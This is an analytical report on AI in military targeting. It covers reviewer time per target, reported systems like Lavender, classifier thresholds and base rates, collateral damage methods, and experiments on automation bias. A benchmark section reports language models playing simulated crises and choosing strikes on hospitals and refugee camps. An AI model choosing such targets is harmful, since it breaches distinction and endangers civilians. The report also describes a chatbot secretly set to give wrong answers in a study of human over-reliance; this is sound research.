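Grouping targets would help. If the 1,000 targets are 250 sites with four aiming points each, the reviewers have almost 58 minutes per site. But they might approve an air base as a whole and overlook the clinic inside its fence. Prior planning helps more. If staff examined 800 of the targets before the war and now need only three minutes to confirm that nothing has changed at each, those checks take 2,400 minutes and leave an hour for each of the 200 new targets. A three-minute check works only if the earlier review was sound and somebody has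 looked at the place since.

A headquarters could also add reviewers. Keeping 14.4 minutes per target at 5,000 targets a day would take 100 reviewers, far fewer than the 2,000 people behind the targeting cell of 2003. Lyngaas reports that the US military needed more people to review and approve potential targets as it gathered more data. Public information doesn't show how many it added or whether their number kept up with the number of targets.

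Other factors can further reduce the time available for each target. Reviewers also spend time on targets that they reject. If they reject half, 1,000 strikes require 2,000 reviews, which leaves 7.2 minutes for each. If only two of the twenty reviewers are lawyers and a lawyer must see every target, 1,000 targets in a day would get less than a minute and a half of legal attention each. Targets may also arrive in bursts. With ten reviewers on duty at a time, 100 urgent targets in one hour would get six minutes each, even if the rest of the day is quiet.

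The average is misleading mainly because it hides the hard cases. If nine targets in ten are easy and need three minutes each, the easy ones take 2,700 minutes on a day with 1,000 targets, which leaves 11,700 for the other 100, or almost two hours each. On a day with 5,000 targets, the easy ones take 13,500 minutes, which leaves 900 for the 500 hard ones, or 1.8 minutes each, less than an easy target gets. The average time per target falls by a factor of five between the two days, but the time per hard target falls by a factor of about 65.

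Reviewers could save time for the hard cases by skimming the easy ones, but they first have to know which are which. A house listed in the database as a command post looks like an easy case if nobody has recorded that a family moved in. Sorting the cases also takes judgement, and headquarters staff under pressure will be tempted to leave it to the software.

### What limits the number of strikes

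Whether the time AI saves goes to review or to more strikes depends largely on which step limits the pace of operations. Lyngaas reports that Kurilla, who later oversaw the 2025 bombing of Iran, recalled that around 2010 the pace of US operations in Afghanistan depended partly on how fast staff could gather and analyse data. Once software speeds up that work, the number of strikes can rise until something else runs short, such as aircraft, missiles, targets worth hitting or people to review them.

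If missiles run short first, the reviewers gain time. A headquarters with enough missiles for 300 strikes a day and twenty reviewers can spend 48 minutes on each target without reducing the number of strikes, as long as the targets stay where they are. If reviewers run short first, every extra minute of checking means fewer strikes that day, and a commander whose superiors measure progress by targets struck has a reason to shorten the checks. A government that buys more missiles without adding reviewers can therefore reduce the time for deliberation, even if the software stays the same.

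When the enemy sets the pace, the minutes that AI saves may allow a check that was previously impossible, or let a crew destroy a launcher before its missile kills anyone. Acting faster can then save lives, including those of civilians.

Extra minutes help only if reviewers can use them to learn something that might change the decision. They need the original images or a second source to compare, and the authority to refuse or delay the strike. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, describes a tool that could help, because it would quickly give a commander who doubts one target others to consider. But a reviewer who sees only a location and a score will probably do no better with fourteen minutes than with three.

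## What changes when a military judgement becomes a calculated score?

An automated assessment is a score, ranking or recommendation that software computes and people use as the basis for their own deliberation or in place of it. A person's score, for example, depends partly on choices that engineers, intelligence officers and commanders made earlier, often before they had heard of that person. Some of the judgement therefore happens months before a strike. People may think more carefully at that stage because nobody is waiting for an answer, but they can't consider the details of a case that doesn't exist yet.

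### From phone records to a ranked list

The best-known example is Lavender, although the Israeli army disputes the anonymous officers' account of it. The hypothetical case of a man who drives a water lorry in a city at war can illustrate how such a system might select a person.

Intelligence officers first choose which data to collect. Suppose they have the driver's phone records, which show that he often calls a member of an armed group and visits a different part of the city every day. They don't have his delivery schedule, which would show that the fighter is a customer.

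Engineers then choose which measurable characteristics, or features, a model compares and which examples it learns from. Fortune (2024), summarising the officers' claims, writes that the data behind Lavender included some Palestinian civil defence workers. A model that learned from them could mistake a rescue worker's habits for a fighter's. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, imagines a model that looks for men of fighting age connected to anyone in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. It would flag many clerks and relatives, and he argues that killing someone for that alone would be criminal. The officers said that Unit 8200, Israel's cyber-intelligence organisation, set Lavender's actual criteria, which are not public.

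The model compares the driver with its examples and gives him a score. Lavender reportedly scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. A score of 83 means an 83 percent chance that the driver is a fighter only if engineers have checked that about 83 of every 100 people with that score are fighters. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that analysts and commanders also need to understand how and why the model produced the target and its level of certainty.

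Someone must then set a threshold, the score above which a person becomes a potential target. If a commander sets it at 85, the driver stays off the list. If the commander lowers it to 80 a week later because the force is running out of targets, the driver goes on the list without having done anything new. According to the officers, Unit 8200 loosened its search criteria in the first weeks of the war, and the looser model produced the 37,000 names.

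Planners also decide how to order the list. They might start with senior commanders, or with people forces can find quickly. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* describes a reported third system, Where's Daddy?, which alerted the military when people identified by Lavender returned home, often to their families. A list that favours people who are easy to find may lead to strikes where nearby civilians are more likely to die.

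The last step is human approval. A reviewer who asks why the driver called the fighter can still take the driver off the list, but the reported 20-second check that a target was male would not have helped him. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, say that Lavender is used at a very preliminary stage, and that lawyers and senior intelligence officers then examine its recommendations and sometimes reject them. Elliott thinks both accounts may be partly true. The army may have built these tools to help analysts search, then used them to validate targets in the rush of the first weeks. A former military lawyer replied to Elliott's article that he had trusted unnamed sources too readily, and that the facts also fit an army that used technology to follow the law and improve its targeting.

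### How many of the people on the list are combatants?

When combatants are a small part of the population, even good software for identifying them (a classifier) can flag many civilians. Suppose an army uses a classifier to score 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 (3 percent) are combatants. If the classifier correctly flags 90 percent of the combatants and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else, its list will contain 27,000 combatants and 19,400 civilians, so only 58 percent of the people on it will be combatants.

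The army can change this result without changing the software, by moving the threshold. The other rows in this table are also invented.

| Threshold | Combatants flagged | Combatants missed | Civilians flagged | Combatants as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29,100 | 900 | 48,500 | 38% |
| Middle | 27,000 | 3,000 | 19,400 | 58% |
| High | 21,000 | 9,000 | 4,850 | 81% |
| Very high | 12,000 | 18,000 | 485 | 96% |

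Lowering the threshold from middle to low adds 2,100 combatants and 29,100 civilians to the list, about 14 civilians for each extra combatant. Raising it from middle to high removes 14,550 civilians but also 6,000 combatants, some of whom may go on to kill soldiers or civilians. Of the people between the middle and high thresholds, 71 percent are civilians, so a reviewer who applies the 58 percent average to everyone on the middle list will be too confident that those near the bottom are combatants.

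"90 percent accurate" can mean several things. The classifier in the example finds 90 percent of combatants, but only 58 percent of the people it flags are combatants. It classifies 97.8 percent of the whole population correctly, though software that flagged nobody would be right about 97 percent. Fortune repeats the officers' claim that Lavender was 90 percent accurate at identifying militants. If they meant that nine in ten people on the list were militants, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not. If they meant that Lavender found nine in ten militants, we can't tell from that figure how many civilians were on the list.

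A second source can remove many of the errors. Suppose analysts check every flagged person against reports from informants, which confirm 90 percent of the combatants and wrongly confirm 10 percent of the civilians. That leaves 24,300 combatants and 1,940 civilians, so the share of combatants rises to 93 percent. This assumes that the two sources' mistakes are unrelated. If the informants suspect the driver because they have also seen him at the fighter's building, their reports add little.

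### Blast circles and casualty limits

The US military was turning parts of these decisions into numbers long before it had Maven. Analysts use collateral damage estimation to predict whether a strike will harm civilians or protected buildings near a target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out five levels of analysis. An analyst draws a circle around the target, whose radius depends on the weapon's effects and likely error. If nothing protected lies inside, the estimate is "low", and forces may attack under the conditions for that level. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level and considers a more specific weapon, a fuze that buries the bomb before it explodes, or another aiming point. At the fifth level, the analyst estimates casualties using tables of population density.

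These calculations also contain value judgements. In the first three levels, the circle marks the distance beyond which a person standing in the open in a summer uniform has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound, and somebody decided that 10 percent was acceptable. Commanders must use the method when they assess proportionality, but a "low" result does not establish whether the target is worth attacking. A syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) shows that the military still teaches the method.

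The 2015 instruction states that the method assumes weapons work as designed and does not count secondary explosions or people who happen to walk or drive past. A strike in Mosul in March 2017 shows how much such gaps can matter. According to Defense Daily, a US bomb aimed at two snipers set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had blocked video surveillance for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. A more precise calculation of the bomb's own blast would not have revealed the civilians or the explosives.

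Preset casualty limits fixed how many expected civilian deaths a commander could accept without asking a superior. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel, traces them to 7 October 2001, when a military lawyer stopped a drone strike on the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because nobody could prove that the four people near him were bodyguards. Gersten says commanders later agreed numbers in advance so that lawyers would not hold up such strikes. The limit was 30 in Iraq in 2003. During much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, though commanders could ask for a higher limit.

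The Pentagon dropped the limits in 2018, saying they were neither effective nor useful. Gersten's experience partly supports that view. When he called General Lloyd Austin at night to ask for a limit of 15, Austin told him to use his own judgement "100 times out of 100". That might mean Gersten asked only when he had a good case, or that the review had become a formality. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, says there is strong evidence that lower limits lead to better outcomes for civilians. David Deptula, a retired general, replies that a limit of zero gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

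Both sides of that dispute need estimates they can trust. Marc Garlasco, who selected targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, says his team used historical census figures and that the Pentagon does not compare predicted deaths with actual ones. A Pentagon spokesman said it was generally impractical to measure how well a single tool reduces casualties, but Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, said the tools needed such checks because predictions and outcomes differ. Without such checks, a strike that the software predicts will kill four people can be approved under a limit of five deaths and kill twelve, and nobody corrects the software.

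### What the law leaves to people

International humanitarian law asks questions of different kinds, and software can help with only some of them.

| Duty | What software can estimate | What people still have to decide or notice |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | How closely a vehicle resembles a tank, or how likely someone is to belong to an armed group | Whether the model's definition of a member matches the law's definition of a lawful target |
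| Proportionality | How many civilians a strike is likely to kill or injure | How much the military advantage is worth, and whether the harm would be excessive |
| Precaution | Which weapon, angle and hour would cause the least harm | Whether it is feasible to wait, and whether something unexpected has happened |

Proportionality requires comparing things that have no common unit. Suppose an attack on a radio relay would probably kill three civilians. Engineers can improve the estimate of three, but a commander cannot determine from data alone whether silencing the relay for a day justifies those deaths. A casualty limit of five would allow the strike without further approval, although three deaths might be excessive for such a small gain. The same limit would require a superior's approval for a strike on a missile launcher that might kill six civilians, even if the launcher was about to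 fire on a town.

Precaution depends on noticing facts that nobody thought to put in the data. A model can count people in a courtyard, but it may not distinguish mourners from a gathering of fighters unless its designers anticipated funerals. The military lawyer who criticised Elliott described what a review can add to a score, though outsiders can't check his account. He wrote that he had taken part in thousands of target reviews and very often found problems that someone without his specialised experience would have missed. He said that raising these problems prevented civilian casualties on several occasions.

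### Prediction and judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a lorry carries water or rockets. Judgement means specifying how good or bad each possible outcome would be. They argue that machine learning reduces the resources needed for prediction but does not perform judgement.

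A simple rule shows how the two fit together. Let *p* be the probability that a person is a combatant, *B* the benefit of striking a combatant and *H* the harm of striking a civilian. A strike does more good than harm on average only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means that:

***p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)**

The threshold is 50 percent if the harm of striking a civilian (*H*) equals the benefit of striking a combatant (*B*), 90 percent if the harm is nine times as great, and 99 percent if it is 99 times as great. A classifier can estimate *p*, the probability that someone is a combatant, but people have to choose *H* and *B*. An army that attacked everyone on the 58 percent list would be acting as though a civilian's death mattered less than 1.4 times as much as the benefit of killing a combatant. The law is less flexible than this rule. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions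 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, though it gives no percentage.

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that better prediction makes human judgement more important. When bread becomes cheaper, people buy more of it and also want more butter. Similarly, when predictions become easier to make, an army makes more of them, and somebody has to decide what the outcomes are worth for each one. Their later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), adds that good data also becomes more valuable.

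Commanders can sometimes make the judgement in advance. If they can define exactly when to take an action, one decision covers thousands of cases and power moves to the top of the organisation. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to work best in logistics and administration, where data is plentiful and goals are clear. In intelligence and planning, they expect people and machines to work together, because the judgements are difficult even with plenty of data. They see a particular danger where the goal is clear but the data is poor, and give a targeting error as an example. In messier situations, even junior soldiers will have to judge whether to trust a prediction and whether acting on it serves the mission.

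Even if better prediction makes judgement more valuable, armies will not necessarily provide more of it. When a classifier flags 46,400 people, there are 46,400 cases to judge. An army can train more reviewers, or it can treat the score threshold as the decision in each case, which costs less. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, also weakens the argument that judgement gains value. In its economic model, better prediction makes judgement more valuable only as long as judgement is not too difficult, and in war it often is too difficult.

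The boundary between prediction and judgement may be hard to find in practice. An article published by CSIS says it will probably blur further as commanders rely more on machine learning. "This building is a military objective" sounds like a prediction, but it includes a judgement about how much military use makes a building a target. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2026) keeps the distinction. He expects AI to improve short-term political forecasts but says nobody can rely on it for judgement. Enemies will also try to make the predictions less accurate. If an armed group learns that changing phones raises a person's score, its members can keep their old ones, while civilians who change phones for ordinary reasons stay on the list.

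### When a language model writes the options

A commander can ask about a classifier's threshold, but the choices in a language model's summary are harder to see. Suppose eleven reports say that a warehouse holds rockets, and a twelfth, the most recent, says that a charity moved in last month. "Multiple sources indicate rocket storage" would accurately summarise most of the evidence but omit the most recent report, which matters most.

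The options a model lists can also narrow the decision. A commander choosing between three kinds of strike may never consider sending a drone for another look. Wood and colleagues warn that such framing can undermine careful judgement. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, proposes that people continuously influence the framing and thresholds, in addition to approving or supervising actions. A commander could, for example, require every list to include the option of not attacking, and every summary to show the newest report that contradicts it.

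*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested which targets language models choose when nobody corrects them. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each crisis, one model played all six fictional countries for 14 turns. Each turn, every country chose three actions from a list of 30 that ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Five of the possible strikes were on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian target an expected number of deaths, such as 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. Each number was the average from three real attacks.

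| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes on civilian targets per simulation (95% confidence interval) | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) |
| Simulations with at least one such strike | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Strikes on dual-use targets per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected deaths per dual-use or civilian strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
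| The same, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

All three models chose civilian targets in some simulations, which Drinkall treats as breaches of the principle of distinction. Only Llama and Gemini showed a statistically significant difference in the number of these strikes. The models did not differ significantly in how often they hit dual-use targets, which can be lawful but need careful assessment. Averaged over all models, expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, an increase that a single-question test would miss.

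Strikes on civilian targets were still a small share of the models' actions. Six countries each took three actions in each of 14 turns, for a total of 252. Choosing at random from the list would have produced about 42 such strikes, and even Llama averaged fewer than four. But an adviser that proposes bombing a hospital once in hundreds of suggestions is dangerous if the person reading them has stopped looking for such mistakes.

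The benchmark has other limits, most of which Drinkall acknowledges. Half the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and some of the countries played states that want to overturn the existing order. The models were commercial versions without military training, and newer ones have replaced them. Drinkall did not give the same scenarios to human officers, so the results can't show whether people would have chosen better.

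### Are people any better?

Human judgement also has faults. An Israeli intelligence officer who used Lavender trusted it more than he did a grieving soldier. "We all lost people on October 7," Ynet quoted him as saying, and he added that the machine "operates objectively". Elliott, who is far more critical of these tools, also doubts that military lawyers could make dispassionate decisions amid the trauma and fury of that first week. Tired or angry officers may treat similar cases differently, perhaps without realising it.

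A fixed classifier gives the same score whenever it receives the same data, so testers can change one detail, such as a person's neighbourhood, and see whether the score changes. They can't run the same test on an officer who remembers the first case. But the score is objective only in the narrow sense that it is consistent. The people who choose the training examples and the threshold for listing someone may be biased by grief, just as an officer may be. Their choices affect every name on the list, whereas a biased officer affects only the cases he reviews.

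Software may be more useful for finding reasons to doubt a target. On USS Vincennes, a simple alarm could have checked the mistaken report that an aircraft was descending against the ship's own data. A similar check could flag any target whose latest image is more than a month old. Targeting experts have suggested comparing targets with public maps, which might reveal a school next to a military site. In Minab, a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV. A map check can find such a school only if the map is correct and the software checks the area beyond the target's outline.

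Mistakes in these checks usually do less harm than mistakes in choosing targets. If software wrongly suggests that an arms depot is a clinic, an analyst may spend ten minutes discovering the error, and that delay can matter if the weapons are about to move. But the same ten-minute check may be the only thing that prevents an attack on patients when the software has labelled their clinic an arms depot.

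## Do people check the machine's advice under time pressure?

A review can stop a mistaken strike only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. It can lead a reviewer to approve a strike on a clinic because the software labelled it an arms depot (an error of commission), or to miss a real threat because the software raised no alarm (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

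Whether a reviewer trusts the machine too much depends on how often it is right and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer who accepts everything makes 10 errors. A sceptical reviewer who catches 5 of the wrong targets but also rejects 20 correct ones makes 25. The sceptic makes more errors but approves half as many mistaken strikes, which is better if bombing the wrong building is much worse than missing a correct target.

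### Patriot and Vincennes

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the two accidents partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and its identification of friend and foe. An error in an automated decision aid set off a series of human and machine failures. Crews routinely used the automated settings by default, which made such failures more likely. An operator who doubted the display would probably have had to go against routine as well.

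The crew of USS Vincennes had correct information and did not use it. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion, writing that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The official investigation supports a narrower claim, that a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending when the ship's data showed otherwise. Perhaps nobody looked at the correct figure and decided to disbelieve it, so misreading under stress may describe the case better than distrust of the machine.

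No AI told Captain Rogers to fire, so a short decision window can cause a fatal error even without AI advice. The two cases also call for different remedies. More suspicion of the equipment might have saved the Tornado, but the captain of the Vincennes needed someone to believe what the screen showed.

### Workload, reliability and design

Reviewers with more to do have less attention left for checking. Horowitz and Kahn consider it well established that difficult tasks and time limits increase automation bias, but experiments that vary only the time available have had less consistent results.

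People can trust a reliable machine too much or too little. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct recommendations has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. But after a visible failure, people may distrust a system that is normally very reliable.

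Interface design affects how easily people can check a machine's advice, as in the mix-up over track numbers on the Vincennes. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the designs that best reduce automation bias encourage users to verify the output independently. Explanations can backfire if they are simplistic or take too much effort to follow, especially with users who know little about AI.

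### Nine countries, 9,000 adults

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries in 2022: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples were representative, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify it.

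In most rounds, respondents then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained, and decided at random whether the advice was correct.

Respondents changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds in which they could. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on how much respondents already knew about AI. The table gives the predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice.

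| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, such as following AI news | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge, from two quiz questions | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience, such as programming or using AI applications | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. People with no background in AI are wary of it, those with some background trust it too readily, and those with the most are better at judging when to question it. The figures in the right-hand column are the least certain, because few respondents had much background in AI. Only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

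Changing an answer was also not always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. Better evidence that knowledge helps comes from respondents who had done badly in practice. Those with more background in AI used its advice more accurately, with accuracy rising from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as background increased. People who were better at the task also changed their answers less often. Those who got every practice round right did so after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right.

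The study can't isolate the effect of time pressure because its harder rounds combined a shorter time limit with a worse view of the aircraft. Respondents changed their answers more often in those rounds, by 3.5 percentage points with AI advice and 4.1 with a human analyst's advice. Since the increase was at least as large with a human adviser, people may have wanted help from anyone when the task was hard.

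### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They invited 529 students on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the test for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which respondents could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

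| | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Predicted chance of doing so when the advice was wrong (95% confidence interval) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3%) | 8.3% (4.4–12.1%) |
| Did not switch in response to correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice, and the difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for each person answering several rounds. This is evidence against the idea that future officers will accept whatever the software proposes. Kahn and colleagues describe it as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

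They count the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they follow bad advice. That is probably an exaggeration. The cadets completed about 1,180 easier rounds. If 44 percent of those came with AI advice, the same share as for all rounds, that would be about 519 rounds, almost exactly the number in the table. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already chosen the answer that the AI then recommended, and keeping such an answer is not aversion. The same problem may make the cadets' advantage look smaller than it was. They had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public, so they probably had more correct answers that they could abandon after bad advice.

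The reason the cadets did better is less clear. Their average score for AI background was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for the public, and West Point teaches all cadets to work with AI. But in the statistical model, being at West Point predicted who would follow wrong advice, while AI background and practice accuracy did not. The cadets were also American volunteers and 72 percent were men, while the public sample came from nine countries and was 43 percent male. The public took the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on experience with chatbots, but acknowledge they cannot prove that training made the difference.

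The experiment measured only errors of commission, so it cannot show whether cadets would notice a school that the software failed to flag. It also did not vary time separately from difficulty.

### Cognitive surrender

In the aircraft experiments, everyone had to answer before seeing any advice. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let people consult an AI chatbot before committing to an answer. Across three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, 1,372 participants answered questions whose obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to answer some questions correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others.

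In the first experiment, with 359 participants, those without a chatbot got 45.8 percent of the questions right. Those who could use one got 71.0 percent right when it was accurate and 31.5 percent when it was faulty. They consulted it on just over half the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer about 80 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out.

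Access to the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 percent, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. This suggests that many participants did not notice the errors, although Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* says the research shows that people rely on AI even when they know it is wrong. An organisation could encourage reviewers to speak up about errors they know about, but reviewers who haven't noticed an error need some other evidence that the answer is wrong.

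### Experiments that change the time

Shaw and Nave's second experiment varied time pressure. Of 485 participants, 228 had 30 seconds for each question and the rest had no limit. When participants had to answer without AI, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. The limit did not make people use the chatbot more, and those who used it followed wrong advice about equally often, 72.3 percent of the time with the limit and 74.6 percent without.

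When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, they found an effect of time pressure. In cases where people consulted a faulty chatbot, the share who rejected its answer and found the right one fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2 percent. The share who rejected it but still got the question wrong rose by about 8 points, to 13.8 percent. Time pressure roughly tripled the odds of adopting the chatbot's wrong answer rather than correctly overriding it, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost no change to a tenfold increase. The time limit seems to have affected people's ability to replace a bad answer more than their willingness to reject one. Part of this may come from the scoring, which counted running out of time as a wrong answer.

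The experiment may also understate the problem for targeting software. Participants had to use some of their 30 seconds to ask the chatbot a question, which left less time for the task. When a system displays its recommendation automatically, accepting it is the quickest option.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure increased reliance on AI advice in a pathology task with 28 participants. The experiment measured how far participants moved from their own assessment towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). The average was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. If someone's first estimate was 20 percent and the AI's was 40 percent, their final estimate would be about 29.6 percent without time pressure and 30.8 percent with it. The difference was statistically significant but small, and moving towards the AI's assessment is a mistake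 only when it is further from the truth than the person's own.

Earlier research is mixed. *Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence that time pressure increases reliance on tools "robust" and cites seven studies. But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which examines AI support in emergency medicine, cites a study in which people were more likely to change their minds and accept the AI's recommendation when they had more time. It takes time to consider advice, so a hurried person may stick with a first impression, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

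| Experiment | Does it vary time by itself? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn, nine countries | No, harder rounds also had worse images | Time cannot be separated from difficulty |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | No, same design | No result on time |
| Shaw and Nave, first and third experiments | No | No result on time |
| Shaw and Nave, second experiment | Yes, 30 seconds or no limit | Similar rates of following wrong advice, but fewer successful corrections in the pooled data |
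| *Stuck on Suggestions* | Yes, with and without time pressure | Reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 |

The best evidence on time pressure comes from two experiments that isolate its effect, but neither involved soldiers or targets, and the best military evidence does not address time pressure.

### Training, displays, delay and a second reviewer

Training has the most support, but some of the evidence is indirect. The cadets' results are encouraging, but they do not show which part of their education helped, or whether any did. Shaw and Nave's third experiment is closer to a test of practice because it changed what people experienced during the task. Of 450 participants, 238 learned after each answer whether it was right, and earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for every correct one. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent for the others,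 and became slightly more likely to accept its correct ones. So they had learned to tell good advice from bad rather than to distrust all of it.

Even so, they accepted more than half of the wrong answers they received. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. An army could give such feedback in exercises, where the instructors know what each target is. In war, a reviewer may not learn for months, or ever, that a strike was a mistake.

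The experiments provide less evidence about confidence displays. Cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as "extensively" tested and trained as when it was still undergoing testing. The researchers had chosen at random whether the advice was correct, so the description carried no information about its accuracy. A reassuring label can evidently change a decision whether or not it is deserved. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of good judgement, and outside the laboratory it usually would be. Shaw and Nave suggest showing users confidence scores or signs of uncertainty but did not test them. Asking users how sure they are may not reveal much, since participants in the third experiment were on average about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

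None of these experiments made people wait before answering. In the closest comparison, Shaw and Nave's second experiment, the group with unlimited time still followed three-quarters of the wrong advice it received, so extra time did not help people who saw no reason to use it. In the low-stakes group of *Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment on AI-supported diagnosis, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong, but less likely to accept its advice when it was right. In the high-stakes group, people who took longer were barely better at resisting wrong advice. However, people chose their own pace and may have been slow because they found a case difficult, so an enforced delay could work differently.

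None of these studies tested a second reviewer as a safeguard. If two reviewers each accepted 80 percent of wrong recommendations and judged independently, 64 percent would still get past both. The figure would be higher if both looked at the same misleading screen. In the nine-country study, people followed a well-trained human analyst more often than any other adviser. Even respondents with a perfect practice score changed their answer about 24 percent of the time on such an analyst's advice, compared with about 20 percent for a well-tested AI. A colleague who has already approved a target may therefore be harder to contradict than the software. A second reviewer is more likely to help if they examine the evidence before seeing either the recommendation or the colleague's decision.

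Asking people to make their own judgement before they see the AI's advice takes time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes an earlier experiment in which people under time pressure responded faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw the advice before deciding. A headquarters that asks for an independent judgement first would lose some of the speed it bought the software for, so it might do so only in cases like the cadet study's easier rounds, where a person can check the answer.

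### From a survey to a command post

Mistakes in these experiments killed nobody, and it is unclear which way that biases the results. Officers who know that a family may be in the building could take more care than someone answering a questionnaire. *Raising the Stakes* gives this some support, because its high-stakes group took longer over decisions with AI support, although they reported about the same trust in the AI. But officers may also fear that hesitating will get their own troops killed, and they may have too few minutes per target to slow down.

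The machine in the experiments was also wrong far more often than a useful targeting system would be. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave wrong answers about half the time, and participants answered only a handful of questions. A reviewer on a 12-hour shift might see hundreds of good recommendations before a bad one. If Lyell and Coiera are right about consistently accurate machines, that reviewer would be less alert than the participants. But an experienced reviewer knows the weapons and the area, and can ask someone for another look, which no participant could do.

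It would therefore be a mistake to apply the cadets' 8.3 percent error rate to the targets in Iran. The comparisons between groups are more useful than the rates, because everyone in an experiment faces the same artificial conditions. These comparisons support teaching operators how a system fails, for example, though nobody knows how many mistaken strikes such training would prevent.

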